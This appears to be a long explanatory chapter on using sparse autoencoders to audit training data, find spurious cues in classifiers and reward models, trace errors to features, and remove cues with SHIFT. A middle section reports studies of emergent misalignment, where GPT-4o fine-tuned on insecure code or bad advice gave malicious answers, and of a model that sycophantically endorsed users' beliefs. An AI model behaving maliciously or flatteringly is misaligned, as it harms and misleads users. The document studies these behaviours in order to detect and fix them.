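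Many high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers keep only pairs whose labels differ in meaning. Since 65,536 latents form over two billion pairs, they also discard latents with purely grammatical labels, and pairs that activate on the same or neighbouring tokens. According to *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier account of the same project, many of the remaining candidates result from poor labels or from a single token that activates both latents. Someone therefore has to read the passages to rule out these cases.

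To test the method, the researchers mixed machine-written texts into 10,000 documents from the Pile, a large public text collection. Some were Croatian texts full of emojis, and others explained baseball rules in slang. The method's candidates included related pairs even when only ten of the 10,000 documents were planted. The researchers also gave a language model the documents in ten batches and asked for up to ten correlations per batch. With 0.5% of the documents planted, the model listed the link between Croatian and emojis in two batches and the link between baseball and slang in four.

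This comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because the researchers recognised the relevant pairs on the candidate list by keywords such as "Croatian" and "emoji". Someone auditing an unfamiliar dataset would not know which keywords to look for.

In 5,000 real internet comments, latents for offensive language occurred together with latents for race, gender and religion. A classifier trained to detect offensive comments on such data could learn to treat any mention of religion as evidence that a comment is offensive.

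### "I hope it is correct"

The most complete example concerns Tulu-3, a language model made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a large set of prompts and responses. Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 of these prompt-response pairs and looked for latents in the prompts that tended to occur with particular latents in the responses. Latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a code for typesetting formulas) in the prompts tended to occur with latents for "hope" in the responses.

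They found this strange, so they read the examples. Many responses to maths prompts contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The people who built the dataset had used a model to write these responses, and the sentence came from their formatting instructions to it. It is unclear whether they meant Tulu-3 to learn it.

The researchers compared parts of the dataset and identified five prompt features that might trigger the phrase. Besides mathematics, these included a question with several parts and the presence of a character. The features tended to occur together in the training data, so the researchers could not tell from the data alone which ones triggered the phrase in the trained model. They therefore varied the features in new prompts and collected Tulu-3's responses.

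Tulu-3 had learned the habit, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's fine-tuned version of the same base model, never used the phrase. Prompts with several parts and a character triggered it even when they asked for code, while single-part prompts without a character triggered it less. The phrase does little harm, but it reads like an expression of doubt, and Tulu-3 seems to produce it partly because of how a question is laid out.

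The language model that searched the same 10,000 examples missed the link. Many of its 100 proposals were true but obvious, such as one linking requests for JSON (a data format) to responses in JSON. A much simpler method, counting repeated phrases, would probably have found the phrase, because it is always the same five words. SAE latents should have a clearer advantage when a cue is a tone or theme with no fixed wording.

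### Whether the model uses the cue

As with the face classifiers, a correlation in the training data doesn't show that a model uses it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model that translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" must become either masculine or feminine. Suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A researcher finds a neuron that is active on these sentences and causes the model to choose the masculine form. The neuron might detect the profession, which would suggest a bias, or that the person is male, which would not. Every training sentence fits both explanations, so telling them apart requires new sentences, such as one about a man who is not a doctor.

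The new prompts for Tulu-3 served the same purpose and showed that the model uses the cue. Finding where this behavior came from requires a further comparison. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a reasonable choice, but its fine-tuning differed from Tulu-3's in many other ways. Fine-tuning the base model again on the same data without the phrase would give stronger evidence.

Another test is to change a feature inside the model. Marks and colleagues did this in 2024 with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. The latents in the table can't be used directly for this because they belong to the reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, and ablating them would not affect Tulu-3. A researcher would need to find the corresponding directions in Tulu-3's own activations.

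Natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, is an example of why both kinds of evidence matter. Lee and colleagues recount that popular datasets for the task contained such strong cues that models could often predict the answer from just one of the two sentences. This is a fault in the data, and a model trained on both sentences might still compare them properly. Researchers therefore also built test pairs on which the shortcuts fail, and models did badly on them.

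### Anthropic's feature-based classifiers

In 2024, before the Tulu-3 work, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic used SAE latents to examine a classifier's training data. They describe their results, reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, as preliminary. They trained classifiers, mostly on machine-written examples, to tell harmful from harmless prompts about biology. Some classifiers took a language model's raw activations as input, and others took its SAE latents.

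One latent counted strongly towards "harmless". It was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italics for headers, which have little to do with whether a request is dangerous. In three of the machine-written datasets it was active in 10–15% of prompts, and most of its activity was on harmless ones.

The team then set this latent to zero and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on most of the machine-written datasets and stayed about the same on prompts written by people. It probably fell because several test sets contained the same spurious cue, which the classifier could no longer use. When the team added formatting text of this kind to harmful prompts, the classifiers built on latents and on raw activations both rated almost all of them harmless.

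The team also looked for cues in the raw activations. They took the individual entries of the activation vector with the largest classifier weights and read the prompts on which these entries were highest. The cue they found this way, polite thanks, had much less influence on the classifiers.

Classifiers that used raw activations and those that used latents performed similarly. Raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. Latents were better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones when the researchers translated machine-written prompts into other languages or encoded them, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90. Bricken and colleagues concluded that raw activations may be better when accuracy matters most, but they considered latents particularly well suited to finding spurious correlations.

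### SAE probes against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested these claims much more broadly. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Their main experiments used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text, and they repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

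To build an SAE probe, they computed each latent's average activation on the "yes" texts, $\bar z_i^{(1)}$, and on the "no" texts, $\bar z_i^{(0)}$. They then trained a logistic regression on the $k$ latents (usually 16 or 128) with the largest gap $|\bar z_i^{(1)} - \bar z_i^{(0)}|$. The competing probes were trained on raw activations using five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

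SAE probes will win on some of the 113 datasets by luck, so counting only those wins could easily make them look useful. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAE probes would help an engineer who already has the five ordinary methods. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

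This doesn't work if the validation data differ from the test data, so for corrupted labels and changed inputs the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

| Setting | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | Chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; average AUC slightly lower with them available |
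| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No average gain |
| Corrupted labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | Eight datasets, with changes such as translation or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

The failures on changed inputs are surprising, because a latent for a general concept should still work when the wording changes. In one dataset, the task was to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the sentences into French. The latent did not respond to the French phrase at all, so its label, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad. Lee and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a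 latent for refusing requests, found in chat-formatted text, did not generalize to ordinary web text.

The team also tried removing latents whose descriptions seemed irrelevant to the task. On the "living room" data and one other dataset, keeping only the most relevant of eight latents raised the AUC on changed inputs by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses from changing the inputs, so spurious latents were probably not the main problem.

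### Bad labels and final full stops

A probe built on latents could be more useful for auditing data even if it is no more accurate, since each latent comes with a description. Kantamneni and colleagues found faults in datasets this way. In one dataset, the task is to tell whether a text was written by a person or by ChatGPT-3.5. A single latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The team found that the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. A probe trained on this dataset could score well partly by using the last character.

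They found bad labels in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where its activation didn't match the label were in fact ungrammatical. The team also asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences. The models' majority vote differed from 25% of the labels, whereas native speakers had disagreed with 13% in an earlier check, so some of the differences may be the models' own mistakes.

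Ordinary probes also led to both discoveries. The team ran the logistic regression trained on the human-or-machine dataset over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it was most active on punctuation. On CoLA, logistic regression also picked out ungrammatical sentences that had been labeled grammatical. This weakens Bricken and colleagues' case for latents, because they searched raw activations one vector entry at a time, and running a whole probe over new text is a fairer test.

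But the team found both faults with latents first and only then checked whether ordinary probes would reveal them. The punctuation cue is easier to recognise in a probe's top tokens once you know about it. Latents are also practical because many already have published descriptions, and they can separate several cues that an ordinary probe would blend into one direction. On the CoLA sentences where the language models rejected the original label, the single latent was more accurate than an SAE probe with 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. This is plausibly because the larger probes had more freedom to fit the wrong labels.

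The descriptions can be misleading. One latent had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors", but it identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. Someone looking for spurious cues could easily have flagged this latent by mistake.

Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that Bricken and colleagues got better results for SAE probes because they tested only one task and may have used too weak a baseline. Bricken and colleagues took each latent's maximum over all the tokens of a prompt, and did the same with each entry of the raw activation vector. This method suits latents better than raw entries, which usually have no meaning of their own. On 60 datasets, taking maxima over tokens raised the share on which SAE probes beat ordinary probes from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when the team also let the ordinary probes combine tokens in a better way, with learned weights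 for each token.

### Reward models and preference data

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People choose the better of two answers to a prompt, and a reward model learns from these choices to score answers. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If people's choices happen to correlate with length or confidence, the reward model may learn to reward those traits, and the language model will then produce longer or more confident answers. The table of latents is well suited to finding such cues, with chosen answers as one group and rejected answers as the other.

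Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Smith and Brinkmann that used SAEs to identify misaligned features in a preference model. They consider the result promising but note that, like several others, it examines a single example. Others have built reward models on SAE latents so that people can see what raises the score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) sorts latents by whether their activity goes with or against human preferences, and uses GPT-4o to describe them. Among the latents that go with human preferences, one responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect, and another to structured, analytical writing about calculations or programming.

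These seem like good things to reward, but the second could also favour an answer that is neatly laid out and wrong. *SparseRM* (2025), a preference model built on latents of Gemma-2-9B, may have a similar problem. One of its test cases is TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The ten latents it relied on most included one for "WRONG, untrue remarks", one for negation or disagreement, and one for joking. The paper takes these as signs that the model has learned to judge whether statements are correct. They could also be shortcuts, since a truthful answer to a question about a misconception often contains a denial.

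We can test whether a model rewards negation rather than truth by changing a statement's wording while keeping the facts the same. The model should give "Bats can see" and "Bats aren't blind" similar scores, and "Bats aren't mammals" a low one. If it scores both denials well but not "Bats can see", it is rewarding negation.

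## Tracing a wrong output to the features behind it

Engineers often start from a single mistake, such as a classifier labeling a photograph of a bee "fly", and try to find which features produced it. They can calculate each feature's contribution exactly in the classifier's last layer, but in earlier layers and in language models they have to estimate it, then check the estimate by changing the suspected features.

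### A bee labelled as a fly

The quantity to explain is the difference between the logits for "fly" and "bee". Since each logit is a weighted sum of the same activations, the difference is too:

$$f_{\text{fly}}(x) - f_{\text{bee}}(x) = \sum_j \big(w_{\text{fly},j} - w_{\text{bee},j}\big)\,\phi_j(x) + \big(b_{\text{fly}} - b_{\text{bee}}\big)$$

Each feature contributes the difference between its two weights, multiplied by its activation. Here is an invented example with three features, in which the constants are equal and cancel out:

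| Feature | Activation | Weight for "fly" | Weight for "bee" | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped body | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| Wings | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Coloured discs | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +1.6 |

The contributions add up to +0.7, so the classifier answers "fly". Without the coloured discs the total is −0.9, and the answer is "bee".

Looking at the "fly" logit alone would have been misleading. Wings add 3.0 × 0.6 = 1.8 to it, the same amount as the discs, but they also add 1.5 to the "bee" logit, so they hardly affect the choice between the two.

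The calculation shows that the disc feature was enough to change the output, but not what the feature responds to in the photograph. It might be blurred flowers in the background. To find out, an engineer would have to look at the images that activate the feature most strongly, or at an activation atlas (a map of feature visualisations), and then test the explanation by editing the photograph.

### Sparse decision layers

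In a real ResNet-50 the sum has 2,048 terms, too many to inspect, and most of them are small. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) keeps the trained network but replaces its last layer with one that uses only 20 to 30 features per class.

They fitted the new layer with the elastic net, a standard method from statistics. For a numerical target $y$, it chooses the weights $\beta$ and the constant $\beta_0$ that minimise

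$$\frac{1}{2N}\lVert X\beta + \beta_0 - y\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right)$$

$X$ has one row for each of the $N$ training examples and one column per feature, rescaled to give each feature mean 0 and variance 1. (For classification, a suitable loss replaces the squared error.) The sum of absolute values $\lVert\beta\rVert_1$ drives many weights to exactly zero. The squared penalty keeps the solution stable when several features carry nearly the same information. The researchers solved the problem for a series of $\lambda$ values, producing layers from empty to dense, and picked the sparsest one whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best.

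The table shows how much this reduced accuracy on some of their tasks. The last two columns give the accuracy when each layer can use only its most heavily weighted features, ten per class for images and five for text. The text classifiers were versions of BERT, an early transformer language model.

| Task | Original layer | Sparse layer | Original, top features only | Sparse, top features only |
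|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0% | 72.2% | 58.5% | 69.8% |
| Ten kinds of place | 83.3% | 77.4% | 83.6% | 77.4% |
| Sentiment of sentences | 91.5% | 90.4% | 53.1% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 82.5% | 55.4% | 82.3% |

The sentiment result shows that explaining an ordinary classifier by its largest weights can be misleading. The original layer's top five features alone did little better than guessing, while the remaining features scored 91.3%.

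To test whether sparse layers are easier to understand, Wong and colleagues showed crowdworkers five features that a layer used for an unnamed class, along with the features' weights. The workers then picked which of three images fitted the features best. The correct answer was the image to which the model gave the highest probability for that class. Workers chose it 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer. With the original layer, they chose it 35.6% of the time, which is close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

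The researchers then found that setting a single feature to zero corrected over 30% of the sparse model's errors on ImageNet. They showed crowdworkers some of these misclassified images next to visualisations of the top feature for the predicted class and the top feature for the correct class, again without class names. The workers thought that the predicted class's pattern was present in 70.7% of the images, and that it matched the image better than the other pattern in 60.1%. When the researchers substituted a random feature, the figures fell to 16.6% and 10.6%. People could therefore see the cause of many of these errors. In one case the pattern was "red tips", and training on pictures of maracas without red tips might improve the model.

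The 30% figure probably overstates how many errors have a single cause. If the wrong class is only slightly ahead, removing almost any feature that favours it will change the answer. The same edit may also make the model misclassify images it had classified correctly.

The sparse model is also a different model from the original, so a fault found in it may not exist in the original. Wong and colleagues checked this in one case, a classifier of toxic comments that its developers had trained not to treat mentions of identity groups as toxic. In the sparse version, identity words were prominent among the features for "not toxic". When the word "christianity" was added to toxic sentences, the sparse model classified them as non-toxic 74.4% of the time. The original model made the same error on 62.2% of these sentences, so it had the fault too, although the fault was not easy to see in its own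 last layer.

### Estimating contributions in deeper layers

A feature in an earlier layer affects the output through everything after it, so it has no fixed weight for "fly" or "bee". Ablation measures its contribution directly by replacing its activation on this input, $z_i$, with zero or an average, $\bar z_i$. The contribution is the resulting change in the logit difference $m$, which is $m(z_i) - m(\bar z_i)$. This takes one run of the model per feature, which is too slow for an SAE with millions of latents.

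The usual shortcut is to multiply the gradient by the change in activation:

$$m(z_i) - m(\bar z_i) \;\approx\; \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\,\big(z_i - \bar z_i\big)$$

A single backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all features at once. In the last layer of a classifier, the gradient is just the weight difference, so the formula gives the exact contributions from the bee example. In earlier layers, it relies on the gradient staying about the same from $\bar z_i$ to $z_i$. Engineers therefore use it to shortlist features, then ablate those features to check.

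The gradient estimate can differ greatly from the effect of ablation. Suppose the output is $\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the feature's activation. This function levels off near 1 for large $z$, so at $z = 6$ the gradient is only about 0.0025 and the estimate is 0.015. Setting the feature to zero lowers the output much more, from 0.998 to 0.5. With a threshold, the estimate can instead be too high. If the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 5)$ and $z$ is 6, the estimate is 6, but ablation changes the output by only 1. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, mention integrated gradients as one remedy. This method averages the gradient over points between the baseline and the actual activation, which takes more computation.

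Both methods can miss a pair of features that each suffice for the wrong answer. Only removing the two together reveals that they matter.

### Comparing a model before and after harmful training

Language models allow a different approach when a fault appears after further training, because there is an earlier version without the fault. Betley and colleagues found such a fault in 2025. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes, the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

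In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment by training models on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance. They asked each model 44 questions, and another model judged whether the answers showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. GPT-4o gave no such answers before this training. It gave them 56% to 71% of the time after training on wrong advice about health, cars, mathematics or science, and 20% of the time after training on insecure code.

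To find the features responsible, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer. They ran the 44 questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen, and kept the top 1,000. They then tested these by steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations at every token:

$$x' = x + s\,w_i$$

They used a positive $s$ to try to make the original model misaligned, and a negative $s$ to try to make the fine-tuned models aligned. They limited the strength so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent.

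Latent number 10 in the ranking had the strongest effect. Steering the original GPT-4o with it produced misaligned answers 57% of the time, and steering against it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In ordinary text it was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several other strong latents responded to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

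This may explain why fine-tuning a model on bad car repair advice can make it malicious in general. A model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning can easily produce bad car advice by making a bad character more active, but the same character also gives bad answers about everything else. The explanation fits the steering results, though steering with the toxic persona latent did not reproduce every effect of fine-tuning. It increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which the fine-tuned models made in large numbers.

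The latent also gave an early warning, since its activation had already risen substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad and the 44 questions still revealed no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. However, finding the latent depended on questions already known to produce misaligned answers. When the researchers repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, but without a steering test, someone would have had to recognise them in that list.

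Further fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code reduced the code model's misaligned answers from 17.7% to 0.1%, so the repair did not require interpretability.

Ranking latents by how much their activation increased misses those that became less active after the harmful training. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most. The latent with the largest drop is most active on the marker that opens each assistant message and on instructional web text that resembles ChatGPT's usual tone. Restoring it by steering brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the latents that repaired the fine-tuned models caused little misalignment when suppressed in the original model. They seem to protect against misalignment, whereas the toxic persona latent drives it.

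### Comparing good and bad answers from one model

Dupre la Tour and Mossing set out to fix two weaknesses in ranking latents by how much they changed. The latents that changed most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour, so the 1,000 candidates may leave out the most important ones. The method also needs two closely related models, one with the fault and one without.

Their alternative, latent attribution, uses a single model that misbehaves only some of the time. They sample a bad and a good completion of the same prompt and estimate how much each latent contributed to each completion. Let $L$ be the log-loss of a completion, which is lower when the model finds the completion more likely. Let $x_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar x$ the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ the gradient of $L$ with respect to $x_t$. The attribution of latent $i$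 is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -\,(g_t \cdot w_i)\,\big((x_t - \bar x)\cdot w_i\big)$$

The same gradient shortcut estimates how much the loss would rise if the latent's direction were returned to its average. The estimate is large if the direction is unusually active in the prompt and strengthening it would make the completion more likely. A plain gradient would also pick out latents that could have produced the completion but were not active.

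The researchers average $\delta_{i,t}$ over the prompt's tokens for each completion, then subtract the good completion's average from the bad one's. Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations $x_t$ are identical and only the gradients differ. Anything that makes both completions likely, such as the topic or the language, therefore tends to cancel. Finally, they average these differences over many pairs.

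They tried this on two models. One had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information (35 pairs of completions), and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have (148 pairs). For each model, they compared the top 100 latents by attribution with the top 100 by change in activation. More of the latents chosen by attribution could steer the model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

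The same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases and had the strongest effect of any latent on either list when the researchers used it to steer a well-behaved model. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% in the health case and unwanted agreement by 40% in the other. These are presumably percentage points, since the well-behaved model in the health case had shown no misalignment before steering. In web text, the latent was most active on heated political argument, and steering with it made the model incendiary, so the researchers called it "provocative". It would have been hard to tell from the bad answers alone that flattering a user and giving malicious advice have a common cause.

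Steering a model towards a latent shows that the latent can produce a behaviour, but often at strengths the model would not reach by itself, so it is weaker evidence that the latent caused the original bad answers. Steering a misbehaving model away from the latent comes closer to testing that, and many of the attribution latents also passed this test.

### Why 9.11 looked bigger than 9.8

Some language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, used to output that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Two groups have traced Llama-3.1-8B's error to quite different components.

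In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the research organisation Transluce released a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, written by a model fine-tuned for the purpose. By automated measures, these descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. They let a user search by topic for neurons active on a prompt and switch them off as a group. Transluce reported that neurons for the September 11 attacks and for Bible verses were active when the model was asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, and that the model answered correctly once such neurons were switched off. The Bible-verse neurons could plausibly contribute to the error, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

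NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads* describes a repair to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens. Gustavo Sandoval's team found that the even-numbered heads specialise in comparing numbers, while the odd-numbered heads do other work. An intervention using eight even-numbered heads in layer 10 corrected the reasoning error, and the university reports a 60% gain in accuracy. Heads are numbered largely arbitrarily, so a clean split between odd and even is surprising and needs testing in other models.

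Both accounts could be right, because a network produces a wrong answer through many steps of computation, and an engineer may be able to correct the answer at several of those steps. Correcting it at one step therefore doesn't prove that the fault began there.

### From one mistake to a kind of mistake

An engineer who traces a single error learns little about how often such errors occur or where else to expect them. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses an SAE to find groups of contexts in which one language model predicts text worse than another.

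For each word in a collection of about 80 million, their SAE takes as input 768 numbers from a separate model, which represent the word in its context, and the probabilities that the two compared models gave the word. It does not use either compared model's activations. The researchers scale up the two probabilities until they make up 70% of the input's total magnitude, because otherwise they might have little effect on the SAE. Each of the SAE's 3,000 latents stands for a group of words with similar contexts and similar probabilities from the two models. The researchers keep a group if the median gap between the two models' probabilities exceeds 0.1, or if one model typically gives the word more than $e$ (about 2.7) times the probability that the other does. A language model then labels the groups, and the researchers correct or discard bad labels.

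An average score would have hidden some differences between the Llama-2 models. Llama-2-13B, for example, was better than the 7B version at informal speech and unusual spellings such as "carn't", but worse at runs of tabs in stories. The chat version of Llama-2-7B predicted the collection much worse overall than the version without chat training, but did better in 17 of the 26 groups that separated the two, including exclamation marks after emotional statements.

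The researchers also checked whether such groups predict what models write. They picked eight strings, such as tabs and commas, that one of two 13B models had predicted better than the other, and counted them in 500 texts that each model wrote freely. Six of the eight differences were in the expected direction and significant at the 5% level. Eight tests call for a stricter threshold, and only three of the differences would pass a standard correction, which divides the 5% by eight. The method shows where a model does worse but not why, because the latents describe the text and not the model's computation.

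One kind of error a robot can make repeatedly is getting stuck. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and controls a robot arm. They recorded 500 simulated attempts at ten household tasks, of which 51.6% succeeded, and trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the model's activations. For each latent, they examined the 30 attempts in which it was most active. For latent 480, 29 of those 30 attempts had failed. This latent was typically active when the gripper stayed almost still beside a moka pot (a stovetop coffee maker) without moving the pot.

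A warning is only useful if the robot can still recover. To find out when it can't, the researchers went back to saved moments of an attempt and let the model continue several times from each one. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which the model's estimated chance of success stays at or below 10%. Before that point, a logistic regression on the latents distinguished eventual failures from successes with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the same method on raw activations, though the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. With a low alarm threshold, it caught 88% of failures in time but also raised an alarm in 64% of successful attempts. With a high threshold, these figures fell to 33% and 14%.

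Some of the correlation between latents and failure may come from the task. The robot put both moka pots on the stove in only 12% of attempts, so a latent that recognised moka pots would correlate with failure even if it had nothing to do with the cause. This is less likely for latent 480, because the failures associated with it came from four tasks. Rogers and colleagues did not change any latents to see whether the robot then succeeded, and standing still next to the pot could as easily be a symptom of the failure as its cause.

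### When the ranking changes from run to run

All of this assumes that the top-ranked features belong to the model, but some are specific to one SAE. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs several times on the same activations with different random starting weights. They ranked the latents by how much worse the model predicted ordinary text when they ablated each one by setting it to zero. They counted a latent as matched if another run had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

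In GPT-2, the most important latents recurred less reliably than randomly chosen ones. An average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Results were similar in four of the other nine models.

The cause is a small number of enormous activation values, found mostly on certain tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models, they make a single direction account for 70% to 99.9% of all the variation in the activations. An SAE must reproduce this direction accurately to achieve a low reconstruction error, but it can do so in many ways. Call the direction $v$, and let $u$ be any direction at right angles to it. One latent along $v$ would be enough. So would two latents tilted away from it by an angle $\theta$ on opposite sides, because their sideways parts cancel:

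$$c\,v = \frac{c}{2\cos\theta}\Big[(\cos\theta\,v + \sin\theta\,u) + (\cos\theta\,v - \sin\theta\,u)\Big]$$

Any $u$ and any $\theta$ below 90° work, so each run can produce a different set of tilted latents. Setting the left-hand latent to zero leaves $\tfrac{c}{2}v - \tfrac{c}{2}\tan\theta\,u$. The sideways part no longer cancels, so the rest of the model receives a large component along $u$ that was never in its activations. In four models, removing only the sideways part of each top latent caused 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole latent, so most of the latents' apparent importance came from the ablation itself.

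Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, ranking only the latents whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is below 0.01 works nearly as well. This removes fewer than 4% of the latents, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 have a match.

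Not every SAE needs this. Rankings were already highly reproducible for the two Gemma-2 models and, in every model tested, for SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of the latent activations. The problem mostly affects designs such as TopK, which limit how many latents are active but not how strongly they activate. Rankings for one specific error may also suffer less than rankings for text in general, because comparing good and bad answers should cancel some of what they share. Delisle and Tan did not test this, but it matters for methods such as SHIFT, which uses a feature's effect on a classifier to choose what to show people as a possible spurious cue.

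Even after the repair, only 44% to 68% of latents had a match in another run. An engineer who traces an error to one latent can train a second SAE to check whether the same direction appears.

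## Removing a spurious cue by editing features

An engineer who has found the features that carry a spurious cue can try to remove the cue by switching those features off. SpuFix does this in the last layer of an image classifier. In earlier layers and in language models, the engineer first has to estimate which features affect the output and then decide which of them are irrelevant to the task.

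*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) for an especially hard version of this problem, in which the cue is perfectly correlated with the label in the training data. A classifier can then fit the data equally well using either the cue or the intended property.

### How SHIFT works

SHIFT needs a classifier built on a language model, the classifier's labelled training data, and SAEs for the language model's activations. It has four steps:

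1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's performance on its training data, and keep the latents with the largest effects.
2. Have a person look at what each of these latents responds to and mark the ones that are irrelevant to the task.
3. Ablate the marked latents by setting them to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same training data, with the latents still ablated.

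To measure a latent's effect, Marks and colleagues look at the classifier's loss $m$, which is the negative log-probability of the correct label, and ask how much it would change if the latent were zero. They estimate this with integrated gradients, using ten points between zero and the latent's actual activation $z_i$:

$$m\big|_{z_i=0} - m \;\approx\; -\,z_i\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{\frac{k}{10}z_i}$$

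They add up these estimates over the tokens of a text, average over texts, and keep the latents whose effect exceeds a threshold.

If the cue is gender and the task is to recognise nurses, a latent for women and a latent for nursing can both reduce the loss on the training data. The ranking can't separate the two, so the method relies on the person in step 2 to do it.

### Professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies that records each person's profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, while their balanced set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that had learned only to recognise gender would be right every time on the training set and half the time on the balanced set.

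The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and used SAEs at several places in each of its layers. The ranking produced 67 latents. For each one, they read the passages of ordinary text that activated it most and checked which words the model became more or less likely to predict when they ablated the latent. They marked 55 of the 67 as irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. This step required no more labels or biographies.

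They also tried SHIFT with neurons instead of latents, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. To give neurons a better chance, they used the balanced set to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, and set those to their average values. They did the same with latents, but set these to zero. Another comparison, concept bottleneck probing, trains a classifier whose only inputs are how closely the model's representation of a text matches each concept in a list. The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data.

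| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group | Male nurses and female professors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 73.2% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 52.3% |
| 55 latents chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 84.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
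| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 93.6% |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. It should be close to 50%. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest profession accuracy.

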